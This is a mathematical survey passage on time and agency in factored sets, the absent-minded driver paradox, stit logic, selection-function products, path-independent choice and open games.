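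When one variable is a function of others, there may be no diagram that shows exactly the right independences. Suppose $X$ is a list of measurements, $Y$ is their average, and $Z$ is the average plus some random noise. Once we know the average, the separate measurements give no more information about $Z$. The average also adds nothing once we know the measurements, since we can calculate it from them. By the rules for reading diagrams, one that expressed both of these facts would also imply that $Z$ is independent of $X$ and $Y$, which is false.

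This is a serious limitation for anyone who starts with a set of worlds and treats every partition as a possible variable, because many partitions, such as whether two bits match, are functions of others. In a factored space, such facts need no special treatment. Each has its determining factors, and two facts are structurally independent if they share none. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues prove that two facts are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. A more general form of the theorem covers independence given a third fact.

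The words "every distribution" matter. If two coins are fair, the first is statistically independent of whether they match, even though the match depends on it. But if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, the chance of a match is 51% after heads on the first and 49% after tails, and the independence is gone. The two coins remain independent of each other with any bias. (The example in *Factored space models* biases the first coin, which leaves the first coin and the match independent as long as the second is fair.)

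A further theorem gives some reason to treat observed independence as structural. If an independence holds throughout even a small region of the possible distributions, it holds in all of them, so an accidental independence requires exactly tuned probabilities. Treating independence as structural is therefore risky where people tune probabilities on purpose, as makers of coins and dice do. Garrabrant mentions the worst case, in which the four possible values of a pair of bits are equally likely. Any two of the first bit, the second bit and whether they match are then independent, which would support three incompatible factorisations at once.

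*Factored space models* still orders facts in time by inclusion of their determining factors, and now calls this order "structural time". Each factor is a source of randomness. If these sources settle one after another, in any sequence, a fact that is structurally before another always settles earlier or at the same moment. The order can also be defined without mentioning factors: $X$ is before $Y$ if everything structurally independent of $Y$ is also structurally independent of $X$.

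Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues also show how to turn a causal diagram into a factored space. Each variable gets one factor for every combination of values that its direct causes can take. For the game, this gives one factor for Yosef's first digit, two for Zoe's replies to 0 and 1, and four for Yosef's replies to 00, 01, 10 and 11. The three digits then have one, three and seven determining factors, so their order is the same as before. In general, one variable is strictly before another in the factored space exactly when a chain of arrows in the diagram leads from the first to the second.

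With these seven factors, we can also state in a single model what Yosef sees and when. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* says that a choice observes a partition if it meets two conditions. The choice must be orthogonal to the partition, so that it has no influence on what it observes. It must also divide into parts, one for each cell of the partition, such that each part makes no difference to the world unless its cell is the one observed. Yosef's last choice meets both conditions for the first two digits. For instance, his reply to 01 makes no difference unless the number begins with 01. His first choice fails the first condition for the second digit, since it helps to determine what Zoe writes. With frames, we had to externalise the first digit before we could say as much.

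Structural time describes the order in which facts become settled. Because it relies on sources of randomness, it matches the order of events only if new sources enter along the way. If Zoe's fixed rule is to copy Yosef's digit, the same factor determines both digits. Each digit is then "before" the other and neither is strictly before, although Zoe writes hers later. The same happens in a deterministic world whose initial state contains all the factors. No later state can have a factor that the initial state lacks, so the initial state is never strictly before anything.

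### What Garrabrant left open

Garrabrant's favourite way to handle time in Cartesian frames is the sequence of partitions, but he is not certain it is the right one. As an alternative, he suggests listing all pairs of partitions such that some subagent could choose the first while observing the second. Coarser choices and observations are always possible, so what matters is how fine one can be given the other. Yosef can choose his last digit while observing the first two, but if he also chooses the first digit, he can observe less. Garrabrant thinks the limit of this trade-off looks much like time.

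He also wondered whether learning something over time might be the same kind of change as describing the world more coarsely, since both can make a property observable. The example of the computer that tests for primes counts against this. Leaving out the computer's temperature makes it observable whether the number is prime. Someone who replied to Garrabrant proposed treating the computer as always hot, which also makes this observable, and claimed that no externalisation produces the resulting frame. The claim is right because externalising never changes which worlds can come about, so the cool worlds remain in the matrix.

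For factored sets, the 2021 paper left open whether any procedure can always determine if a given order in time follows from given facts about independence. Checking models of increasing size would work only with a limit on how large a model one has to check. Matthias Mayer, who co-wrote *Factored space models*, took up the question in his bachelor's thesis, *Causality with Deterministic Relationships*. In a post about the thesis, *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, he reports that he showed inference is decidable, meaning that such a procedure exists. A procedure that always finishes may still be too slow to use, and Garrabrant also wanted a fast one.

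The definitions are harder to apply when there are infinitely many factors. If each toss in an endless series of coin tosses is a factor, changing any one toss doesn't affect whether heads comes up only finitely often, so no particular toss is indispensable. If the determining factors are those that every sufficient set contains, this fact has none, and it counts as coming before the first toss. Garrabrant discusses three ways to extend the definitions and prefers one that first merges the factors into finitely many. He does not rule out that the strange result is a virtue, since by a theorem of Kolmogorov's, every such fact has probability 0 or 1.

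Later work goes partly beyond the finite case. *Countably Factored Spaces* allows an infinite list of factors and proves that orthogonality implies independence, but does not prove the converse. Mayer's *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) defines determining factors for general random quantities and characterises the independences that follow from an independent family.

The motive for this work comes partly from physics, since continuous time has infinitely many moments. Causal diagrams connect each variable to its immediate predecessors, but in continuous time there is always another moment between any two. The definition of "before" in a factored set doesn't use immediate predecessors, so Garrabrant hopes that it will extend to continuous time.

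Garrabrant also defines an order conditional on an event, by comparing determining factors only within the worlds where that event occurs. He leaves open whether this order means anything important, but it might describe cases in which time seems to run in different directions at different levels of description. A decision is one such case, because its effects come after it, while the agent's expectation of those effects helps produce it. He tentatively proposes treating the expectation as a coarser version of the effects. The expectation could then come before the decision, and the detailed effects after it.

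## The absent-minded driver: one policy or a separate choice at each step

Frames and factored sets start from finished worlds, so someone has to work out the order of moves or supply it. Game theorists usually write the order down at the start, in a game tree. With a tree, we can ask whether a lasting agent should choose one policy for the whole game or choose separately at each step. This makes little difference for Yosef, but it changes what a driver can do when he cannot tell two exits apart.

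### Game trees and information sets

Each node of a game tree is a sequence of moves. In the three-digit game, the tree starts at the empty sequence, branches to 0 and 1, then to 00, 01, 10 and 11, and ends at the eight finished numbers. At every node before the end, a player or chance moves.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, partition a player's decision nodes into information sets. She knows which set she is in, but not always which node. Every node in a set must offer the same moves, since otherwise she could use the moves to tell the nodes apart. A policy, which game theorists call a pure strategy, assigns one move to each information set. It is a choice function on the sets of available moves, like the can-collecting robot's choice of one action for each battery level.

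Yosef sees every digit, so he has five information sets: one at the start and one after each of 00, 01, 10 and 11. With two moves at each, he has the same 2⁵ = 32 policies as before, and each contains two instructions that he will never use. These four, for example, differ only in what he would write after a first digit of 1:

| Start | After 00 | After 01 | After 10 | After 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
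| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four policies lead to the same number whatever Zoe does, so they are four copies of the row "0, then copy" in Yosef's matrix. Each of the other rows also has four copies, so the 32 policies include only 32 ÷ 4 = 8 that differ in outcome.

Suppose Yosef still sees Zoe's digit but forgets his own first one. The nodes 00 and 10 now form one information set, and 01 and 11 form another. With three information sets he has 2³ = 8 policies, the same eight as before. Forgetting his own move does not hurt him if he plans ahead, because he loses only redundant instructions.

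Game theorists would still say that this Yosef has imperfect recall. Perfect recall requires that all nodes in an information set follow the same sequence of the player's own information sets and moves, so that the player always knows what they previously knew and did.

### One agent for each information set

Harold Kuhn (1953), in *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information*, suggested thinking of a player as a team of agents, one for each information set, partly to allow for players whom the rules force to forget. Reinhard Selten (1975) used the idea to define a stricter kind of equilibrium. In the agent form of a game, each of a player's information sets has its own agent, and every one of these agents receives that player's payoff.

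In this form Yosef is a team of five agents. The team has the same 32 combinations of moves as before, but each agent can change only its own move and has to take the other four as given.

With perfect recall, this restriction does no harm. Piccione and Rubinstein cite the standard result that the whole plan is optimal if, given suitable beliefs, no agent can improve the expected payoff by changing its own move alone. This condition must hold at every information set, including those the plan never reaches.

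The result fails for a forgetful player. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, someone chooses left or right, forgets which she chose, and then chooses again. Suppose two rights are worth 2, two lefts are worth 1, and one of each is worth 0. "Left both times" passes the test, because changing either move alone lowers the payoff from 1 to 0, but a single planner would choose "right both times".

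If the driver remembered her first move, "left both times" would fail. The agent who acts after a right would choose right again, so the agent at the start would do better to choose right. This argument depends on a move that "left both times" never reaches, which is one reason for a policy to keep instructions for points it never reaches.

### The driver and his time slices

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example is about a man in a bar planning his midnight drive home. The highway's first exit leads into a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both he will have to spend the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

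Both exits therefore belong to one information set. He has only two policies, and neither takes him home. Exiting whenever he can gives 0, and always driving on gives 1. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absent-mindedness, where a single path through the tree passes through the same information set more than once.

Tossing a coin in the bar to decide between the two policies cannot help, since it only averages 0 and 1. But he can do better by tossing a coin at each exit. If he drives on with probability $p$ each time, he reaches the second exit with probability $p$ and takes it with probability $1-p$, so his expected payoff is

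$$0\,(1-p) + 4\,p(1-p) + 1\,p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

A fair coin gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The slope of the payoff curve is $4 - 6p$, which is zero at $p = 2/3$, where the payoff peaks at 4/3. The driver then ends up in the disastrous area with probability 1/3, at home with probability 2/9 and in the motel with probability 4/9.

Such an advantage is possible only with absent-mindedness. The mathematician John Isbell proved in 1957 that without it, some policy is at least as good as any rule for randomising at each step. Conversely, suppose a path meets the same information set twice, and the player has to move differently each time to follow it. If the end of that path pays 1 and every other ending pays 0, then every policy earns 0, but randomising at each step sometimes earns 1.

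Now divide the driver by time, with one agent at each exit who chooses independently:

| Agent at the first exit | Agent at the second exit would exit | Agent at the second exit would drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 0 |
| Drive on | 4 | 1 |

As a team, the two slices can drive on and then exit, which gives 4. The driver can only choose pairs in which both slices do the same thing, so "exit, exit" gives him 0 and "drive on, drive on" gives him 1. In the terms of Cartesian frames, he is an additive subagent of the team, equivalent to the team after it commits never to do different things at the two exits. He is restricted in this way because he can't remember whether he has already passed the first exit, not because he chose to make the commitment.

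When Yosef was divided into time slices, no slice could ensure that both of his digits were 0, but together they could do only what the lasting Yosef could. The driver's slices, by contrast, can together do more than he can. The agent form avoids this by dividing a player by information set instead of by time. The driver has one information set and therefore one agent, who may have to act twice.

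Itzhak Gilboa objects to this setup in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), arguing that no information set should contain two decision nodes on the same path. His model replaces the driver with two agents and chooses at random who acts first. If both randomise in the same way, the only equilibrium is to drive on with probability 2/3, as in the original plan.

But the new game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always drives on, even though neither knows who comes first. Half the time, the one who drives on comes first and the other takes the exit home, so the expected payoff is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. Piccione and Rubinstein point out in their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), that a single driver cannot achieve this payoff.

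The driver could also get home every time if he could leave himself a sign. Hanging something on the mirror after passing an exit would give him two information sets. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such devices. For an embedded agent, though, the number of policies depends on such physical facts, because what it can tell apart later depends on the traces that earlier events leave in it or around it.

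### Whether to change the plan at an exit

Suppose the driver has no coin and has planned to drive on. When he reaches an exit, he assigns a probability of 1/2 to being at each one, because his plan takes him past both. Exiting now would be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, twice the value of his plan. He has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed, yet he seems to have a reason to change his plan.

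If he then reflects that he would also have exited earlier, he will conclude that he is at the first exit and should drive on, which makes the reasoning circular.

A coin does not remove the problem. With $p = 2/3$, the driver sees the first exit on every journey and the second on two-thirds of them. If he plays many times, 60% of the exits he sees are therefore first exits. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that he is at the first exit. If he can now choose a new $p$ for this exit and any later one, he expects

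$$\alpha\,(4p - 3p^2) + (1-\alpha)(4 - 3p)$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, this is greatest at $p = 1/3$, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. But a driver who used $p = 1/3$ from the start would average 1 per journey, less than the original plan's 4/3.

The promised gain comes from combining two plans. The driver assumes the old plan brought him here, which gives him a good chance of being at the second exit, but he chooses as though the new plan applied only from now on. The only plan he would never want to revise this way is $p = 4/9$, which is worth about 1.19.

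The 60% probability of being at the first exit may be wrong. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule that divides the probability of each complete journey equally among the exits the driver reaches on it. This rule gives the first exit a probability of 2/3, but the original $p$ remains best only if the driver is certain of being at the first exit ($\alpha = 1$).

The alternative rule also leads to bad bets. Suppose the driver is equally likely to be sent down a short road with one exit or a long road with two, and he always drives on. Under this rule, he gives the short road a probability of 1/2 whenever he is at an exit. At each exit, someone offers him a bet that pays $1.10 if he is on the short road and costs $1 if he isn't. He accepts every time, so he wins $1.10 on half his journeys and loses $2 on the other half. If he counted exits instead, he would give the short road a probability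 of 1/3 and refuse the bet.

A probability can change without any news. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry describe a passenger in a car that has a 1/2 probability of exiting at each of two indistinguishable exits. At the start, the chance that the car passes both is 1/4. At an exit it is 1/3, because two-thirds of the exits the passenger sees are first exits, where the chance is 1/4, and the rest are second exits, where it is 1/2.

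Suppose a $30 ticket pays $100 if the car passes both exits. A ticket bought at the start loses $5 on average, but one bought at an exit gains $3.33 on average. The passenger should refuse the ticket at the start and buy one at every exit, and could plan to do so in advance. With this plan, the passenger loses $30 on half of the journeys, loses $60 on a quarter and gains $140 on a quarter, for an average gain of $5 per journey.

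So the driver's beliefs can change without giving him a reason to change his plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) defend this view in *The Absent-Minded Driver* and deny that there is a paradox. They argue that the driver at an exit can choose only what he does there. When he makes that choice, he treats what he would do at the other exit as fixed, although he knows that the same reasoning applies at both.

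To see what follows, let $q$ be the probability of driving on at the other exit. The chance of being at the first exit is then $1/(1+q)$, and the two choices are worth

$$\text{drive on: } \frac{(4 - 3q) + q}{1+q} \qquad\qquad \text{exit: } \frac{4q}{1+q}$$

The difference between them is $(4 - 6q)/(1+q)$. If $q$ is less than 2/3, he should drive on with probability 1, and if it is more, he should exit with probability 1. He can use the same probability at both exits only if he is indifferent, which happens at $q = 2/3$, where each choice is worth 1.6. This value of $q$ matches the original plan because the numerator $4 - 6q$ is also the slope of the payoff curve he used in the bar.

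Piccione and Rubinstein had already described this test, thanking Aumann and Roger Myerson, and had proved that every optimal plan passes it. Board shows in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* that an optimal plan can fail the test when information sets do not form a partition. This happens, for example, with the information sets of a driver who recognises the first exit but can't tell at the second which exit it is.

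Aumann and his co-authors regard control over the other exit as wizardry. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it is just as mysterious to treat a change of mind as a single event when the same situation will arise again. They describe a driver who runs a program at each exit to compute his action. The program then prompts him to keep it or replace it with one that drives on with some fixed probability from then on, so he does control his later behaviour. If the program uses $p = 2/3$ and he assumes that he has always kept it, he will calculate that switching to $p = 1/3$ is an improvement.

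That answers the charge of wizardry, but it doesn't make replacing the program a good idea. A driver who follows this advice replaces it at the first exit and averages 1. He wrongly assumes that he would have kept it on an earlier occasion. Piccione and Rubinstein call sticking to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", although they are unsure how to resolve the conflict between the two ways of reasoning.

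Part of the difficulty is that the driver's action at the first exit determines whether the driver reaches the second, so "I am at the second exit" is not a state of the environment in Savage's sense. For the same reason, we cannot use "first exit" and "second exit" as the columns of a Cartesian frame in which the driver chooses a row.

### Seeing to it that

In a game tree, a move is a label on a branch. Philosophers of action have developed a logic that treats a choice as a set of histories and directly describes what an agent brings about. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu (2001) set out this logic of "seeing to it that", or stit, in *Facing the Future*. John Horty (2001) applies it to obligation in *Agency and Deontic Logic*.

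Time in this logic is a tree of moments that branches toward the future, and a history is a complete path through the tree. At each moment, an agent's choice partitions the histories that pass through it. The agent can determine which cell the actual history will be in, but not which history within that cell. For Yosef, the moments look like this if he starts with 0:

| Moment | Histories through it | Yosef's choice |
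|---|---|---|
| Start | all eight numbers | {000, 001, 010, 011} or {100, 101, 110, 111} |
| After 0 | 000, 001, 010, 011 | one cell, because Zoe moves |
| After 00 | 000, 001 | {000} or {001} |
| After 01 | 010, 011 | {010} or {011} |

If two histories are still together at the next moment, they must be in the same cell. Yosef cannot choose between 000 and 001 at the start, because they stay together until he writes his last digit. A choice at a moment is always a single step, so he has no cell that corresponds to a whole policy.

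Let $H_m$ be the set of histories through the moment $m$, and let $K(h)$ be the cell of the agent's choice that contains the history $h$. In one common version of the logic, the agent sees to it that $A$, at $m$ on $h$, if

$$K(h) \subseteq A \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_m \not\subseteq A$$

where $A$ is the set of histories on which the statement is true. The choice must guarantee $A$, and $A$ must not have been inevitable. This asks for less than control does in a frame. Someone who takes an umbrella without knowing the weather sees to it that she has an umbrella or the sun shines, since this could have been false. She does not control it, because leaving the umbrella at home would not prevent the sun from shining.

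When several agents choose at the same moment, their choices must be independent, meaning that any selection of one cell from each agent must have at least one history in common. Xavier and Yvonne satisfy this condition. For example, his choice of 0 leaves 000, 001, 010 and 011, her choice of 1 leaves 010, 011, 110 and 111, and the two sets share 010 and 011.

If Yvonne never sails in a storm, the condition rules out her and the weather choosing at the same moment, because no history contains both sailing and a storm. One of them has to choose first. The condition also rules out the case of the householder and the visitor, whose rules can't both hold in any world.

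So no agent can see to it that another agent sees to something at the same moment. Suppose Xavier's cell guaranteed that Yvonne sees to it that $A$. By independence, his cell shares a history with each of hers, so all of her cells would lie inside $A$. That would make $A$ inevitable, so she could not see to it. To influence what Yvonne does, Xavier has to act at an earlier moment.

Horty represents a plan as a strategy, which assigns to each moment in some part of the tree one of the cells available there. A history complies with the strategy if it stays in the assigned cell at every such moment it passes through. Suppose Yosef's strategy assigns the cell with first digit 0 at the start, {000} after 00 and {011} after 01. Only 000 and 011 comply, the two worlds in the row "0, then copy". This strategy ensures that his last digit matches Zoe's, which no single choice at the start could do.

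Horty leaves out instructions for moments that the strategy itself excludes, so Yosef has eight strategies and there are no duplicates to delete.

With a chain of choices, unlike a single choice, the outcome may not reveal the agent's strategy. We can tell from the finished number 000 which cell Yosef chose at each moment, but not which strategy he followed, because both "0, then 0" and "0, then copy" allow it. Strategies are therefore better suited to describing what an agent can ensure than what he was doing on a particular history.

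This logic gives the driver the strategy that the slices had. He can choose the cell that contains home and the motel at the first exit, and the cell that contains only home at the second. The basic theory describes what is in his power, but not what he can tell apart. To model his absent-mindedness, we have to add that the two moments look alike to him and that he can only follow a strategy that chooses the same kind of act at both. We can't tell from the cells alone which acts are of the same kind, because "exit" at the first exit and "exit" at the second contain different histories.

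### Actor-moments and the case for policies

If every choice is a single step, we may not need the idea of a lasting agent at all. The short post *You Only Get One Shot* proposes treating "actor-moments" as more basic than lasting agents. An actor-moment takes one action and then becomes part of history. Its decision leads to a future that may or may not contain similar actor-moments.

On this view, learning is a special case of self-modification, which is itself a special case of building a successor. The idea fits embedded agents because everything such an agent does changes it a little, along with the rest of the world. In the dualistic loop, by contrast, the agent that receives the next observation is the same agent in a new state.

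The proposal is explicitly an aid to intuition. Its author accepts that lasting agents are a good approximation for most actors we meet, which natural selection has shaped to hold together and endure. A commenter thought the proposal was more like an intuition pump for short-sightedness. But an actor-moment can care about the distant future even if it acts only once. The author suggested that a short-sighted one would at least have to be indifferent to whether similar actor-moments follow it.

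The theory of Cartesian frames does not require an agent that lasts over time either, since *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* leaves open whether an option is a single movement or a long policy. The absent-minded driver problem requires a choice between these readings.

If we treat the driver as two unconnected actors, one at each exit, they can choose differently from each other, which he cannot do. If we add that neither knows which exit it is at and that each takes the other's behaviour as given, we get the test that Aumann and his co-authors use. The best plan passes this test, but worse plans may pass too. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. A driver who plans always to exit would know that he was at the first exit. If he drove on just this once, he would exit at the second and get 0, so he would keep to his plan and get 1. He would get 2 by always driving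 on.

Aumann and his co-authors reply that the driver can coordinate his actions only at the planning stage, before he sets out. That may be true of a person who cannot rethink his whole route at each exit, but it is less convincing for someone who can recall the plan or work it out again.

Wei Dai makes this case in a 2009 post that is also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. He proposes that the driver should recalculate the best advance plan at each exit and carry it out. Dai also points out that, without a coin, no plan in the original problem passes the test by single actions, because a driver who always exits would want to drive on, and one who always drives on would want to exit. There is still a best plan, which is always to drive on, and it is worth 1.

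Dai's solution follows updateless decision theory, which evaluates a policy over all possible worlds without first eliminating any. He represents the journey as a program that calls the driver's decision procedure twice, with independent random inputs. The procedure computes the average payoff for each way it could respond to these inputs, without considering which exit it is at, and finds that the average is highest when it exits on one-third of them.

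Dai himself found this unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe, because it makes no use of the probability of being at the first exit. A commenter worked out what happens if that probability stays in the calculation and changes with $p$, so that $\alpha = 1/(1+p)$. The expected payoff at an exit becomes

$$\frac{8p - 6p^2}{1+p}$$

which is greatest at about $p = 0.53$. The same commenter explained why the driver should not maximise this figure: it is an average over the exits he sees, so a journey past two exits counts twice although it pays only once. The average per journey is about 1.28, less than the 1.33 of the original plan.

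| How the driver decides | Probability of driving on | Average payoff per journey |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan made in advance | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| One action at a time, the other exit taken as given | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Highest average over the exits he sees | about 0.53 | 1.28 |
| A plan for both exits that he never wants to revise | 4/9 | 1.19 |

These results favour choosing a policy, as long as the same rule operates at both exits, which depends on the physical facts. If the driver is sleepier at the second exit, or a passenger takes the wheel, two actor-moments with separate choices would be the better model.

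How much of a plan can reach a later actor-moment also depends on its connection to the earlier one. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine an officer who can see a battlefield but cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery officer. He may still be able to send a message to open fire. Similarly, someone may be unable to memorise a detailed report but still remember what she decided to do about it. Her later self can then carry out the plan without knowing the reasons for it.

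## A two-move game solved backwards: combining choice rules step by step

Frames list what an agent can do, and trees add the order in which it can do it. To determine which option the agent takes, we also need a choice rule and, if there are several decisions, a way to combine the rules.

Suppose Ada chooses L or R, then Bruno sees her move and chooses l or r. Each entry gives Ada's payoff first, then Bruno's.

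| | Bruno picks l | Bruno picks r |
|---|---|---|
| Ada picks L | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Ada picks R | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

Ada would most like to reach Ll, but she can't count on it, because Bruno does better with r after L. Game theorists solve such games by backward induction, working out the last move first. Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva turned this method into a general operation on rules of choice.

### Selection functions and their product

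A valuation is a function $p : X \to R$ that gives each option in $X$ a value in $R$. A selection function takes a whole valuation and returns one option:

$$\varepsilon : (X \to R) \to X$$

Escardó and Oliva's *Sequential Games and Optimal Strategies* gives the example of someone who picks a petrol station by price. If prices change, she may stop at a different station, but her selection function, "take the cheapest", stays the same. She can also use it to choose a hotel or a pair of trousers. Ada and Bruno use another selection function, "take the option with the highest value", each applying it to their own payoff.

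A selection function needs a single value for each option. Ada's matrix has two values in each row, so she can't apply her rule until she knows how Bruno will reply. The product of two selection functions supplies his replies. Let $\varepsilon$ be Ada's rule, $\delta$ Bruno's rule and $q(x, y)$ the outcome of her move $x$ and his move $y$. Then

$$b(x) = \delta\big(y \mapsto q(x, y)\big), \qquad a = \varepsilon\big(x \mapsto q(x, b(x))\big), \qquad (\varepsilon \otimes \delta)(q) = (a,\, b(a))$$

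In words, $b(x)$ is what Bruno's rule picks once Ada has played $x$. Ada's rule then values each of her moves together with Bruno's reply to it. With the payoffs in the table:

- After L, Bruno compares 1 with 2, so $b(L) = r$.
- After R, he compares 0 with 1, so $b(R) = r$.
- Ada compares 0, her payoff from Lr, with 2, her payoff from Rr, so $a = R$.

The product is (R, r), which pays Ada 2 and Bruno 1.

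Ll would have given Ada 3 and Bruno the same 1. A single agent who made both moves and cared at all about each payoff would therefore never pick Rr. This is a small example of an irrational group made of rational individuals, which Garrabrant and colleagues wanted to study.

The result also depends on who moves first. If Bruno moves first and Ada sees his move, she answers l with L and r with R. Bruno gets 1 either way, but his selection function has to return one option, so how he breaks the tie determines whether Ada gets 3 or 2.

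### Longer games

For a game of three rounds, we combine the first rule with the product of the other two, and so on for longer games. Suppose round $i$ has the selection function $\varepsilon_i$, and let $q_{x_0 \dots x_{k-1}}$ be the outcome as a function of the remaining moves once the players have made the moves $x_0$ to $x_{k-1}$. The next move is then the first component of

$$(\varepsilon_k \otimes \dots \otimes \varepsilon_{n-1})(q_{x_0 \dots x_{k-1}})$$

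Escardó and Oliva prove that these moves make up an optimal strategy, meaning that after any sequence of moves, including sequences that depart from the strategy, the outcome meets the next round's standard. If every rule maximises its own player's payoff, game theorists call such a strategy a subgame perfect equilibrium.

The theorem is about rounds, so the same player may choose in several of them. Suppose that in the three-digit game Yosef wants the finished number to be as large as possible and Zoe wants it as small as possible. The rules for the three rounds are then maximise, minimise and maximise. Yosef's last digit is always 1. Zoe therefore compares 001 with 011 after a first digit of 0, and 101 with 111 after a first digit of 1, and writes 0 in both cases. Yosef's first digit then decides between 001 and 101, so he writes 1, and the number is 101.

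A round can use a standard other than the maximum, as long as some option always meets it. Escardó and Oliva call a function from valuations to values a quantifier. The talk *Bar Recursion Tutorial* (2026) gives the minimum and maximum as examples. The average is also a quantifier, but no selection function can attain it in general, because if one option is worth 0 and the other 1, neither is worth 1/2.

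The product also works for games with no fixed number of rounds, as long as finitely many moves always settle the outcome. *Selection functions, bar recursion and backward induction* (Escardó and Oliva, 2010) uses such games to explain bar recursion, a technique from proof theory that generalises backward induction. *Higher-order Games with Dependent Types* (2022) extends the theorem to games in which the available moves depend on earlier ones, such as noughts and crosses, where a player can't use a square that is already full.

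Ties are harder to deal with. Each rule could return all of the best options, but *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (2018) reports that no selection function of this kind computes the set of all subgame perfect plays. The product of such rules therefore can't be relied on to return every play that backward induction allows.

The theorem also assumes that whoever moves has seen all the earlier moves. If we gave the absent-minded driver a separate rule at each exit, the product would be "drive on, then exit", which he can't carry out.

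### Choosing from part of a menu

"Choice function" can mean a function that picks a member from each cell of a partition, but economists use the term in an older sense. Their choice function $C$ takes a menu $A$ and returns the options chosen from it, so $C(A) \subseteq A$. The menu varies, and the preferences behind the choice are left implicit. For a selection function, the set of options is fixed and the valuation varies.

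The economist Charles Plott asked when it makes no difference whether someone chooses from a menu in one step or in several. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, gave several sets of axioms for this property, which he called path independence. In its usual form, it requires for all menus $A$ and $B$ that

$$C(A \cup B) = C\big(C(A) \cup C(B)\big)$$

So one can divide the menu into parts, choose from each part, and then choose among the options chosen, and the result must match a single choice from the whole menu.

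A diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine fails this test. Suppose the wines cost 10, 20, 30 and 40, and she takes the only bottle if there is just one.

| How the list is divided | Winners of the parts | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Not divided | – | 20 |
| 10 and 20; 30 and 40 | 20 and 40 | 40 |
| 10; 20, 30 and 40 | 10 and 30 | 30 |

A waiter who knows her rule can raise the bill by splitting the wine list.

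*A short way to stability* (2025) derives path independence from two simpler conditions. Consistency requires the choice to stay the same when unchosen options disappear. The diner violates it, since she takes the 20 wine from the full list but the 30 wine if only those two remain. Substitutability requires an option chosen from a large menu to remain chosen when other options become unavailable. A skier who takes a left and a right ski together, but has no use for either alone, satisfies consistency but violates substitutability. If we offer her the skis one at a time, she turns down both, though she would have taken the pair.

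*Mathematics of Plott choice functions* explains that a choice function that always returns one option is path independent exactly when it picks the highest option in a fixed ranking without ties. Functions that can return several options don't have to follow a single ranking. For example, the rule of always buying both the cheapest and the most expensive wine is also path independent.

If Ada made both moves in her game with Bruno, she would keep Ll from the pair Ll and Lr, and Rr from the other pair. She would then pick Ll, as she would if she chose from all four outcomes at once. When Bruno makes the second move, he keeps Lr and Rr, and Ada picks Rr. Path independence therefore supports choosing step by step only if the same rule applies at every step.

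The theorem about products doesn't require path independence. Suppose the diner chooses a shelf and then a bottle, with the 10 and 20 wines on one shelf and the 30 and 40 wines on the other. If she uses her rule for both choices, the product gives the 40 wine. The strategy is optimal in Escardó and Oliva's sense, because each choice follows the rule for its round, but she would order a different wine from a single list. So an agent whose rule is not path independent may act differently depending on how its decision is divided into steps, even if it remembers everything.

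### Open games

The product puts Bruno's replies into Ada's valuation, but it starts from the outcome function of the complete game. In *Compositional Game Theory*, Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016) wanted to build large games out of small ones, so they needed to describe part of a game before knowing the rest. They call such a part an open game.

An open game has a set of strategies, and it determines which strategies are best in a given context. A context $(x, k)$ consists of a state $x$, which represents what happened before, and a continuation $k$, which gives a value to every move available in this part of the game. For a single maximising player, a strategy $\sigma$ is best in the context $(x, k)$ if the move $\sigma(x)$ has the highest value under $k$.

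If Ada picks R, Bruno's context consists of the state R and a continuation that gives l the value 0 and r the value 1. Nothing happens before Ada's move, so only the continuation matters in her context. If Bruno always picks r, her continuation gives L the value 0 and R the value 2. Each player is therefore part of the other's environment, with Ada in Bruno's past and Bruno in Ada's future.

When one open game $G$ precedes another, $H$, the continuation for $G$ has to include the reply from $H$. If the players in $H$ use the strategy $\tau$, and $k$ is the continuation for the whole, then the continuation for $G$ is

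$$k'(y) = C_H\big(\tau,\, y,\, k(P_H(\tau, y))\big)$$

This is easiest to read from the inside out. $P_H(\tau, y)$ is the move that $H$ makes in reply to $y$, and $k$ gives the value of that reply. The coplay function $C_H$ then determines what $G$ gets back. Ghani and colleagues illustrate coplay with the example of giving money to a friend who knows about champagne and asking him to buy a bottle. The money's value to the giver depends on what the friend does with it and brings back.

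*A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) gives this feedback as a reason to prefer open games to the usual method of sequencing selection functions. With the usual method, the modeller supplies the earlier game's utility function from outside, although in practice it comes from the later game. The paper also extends approximation from selection functions to open games.

A context is closely related to a column of a Cartesian frame. If we list all four of Bruno's strategies as columns, Ada's payoffs are:

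| Ada | Always l | Always r | l after L, r after R | r after L, l after R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The whole matrix shows that Ada can guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by picking R. Each context contains only one column, which shows what is best for her in that context. Composing the two games then leaves the columns that also fit Bruno's interests.

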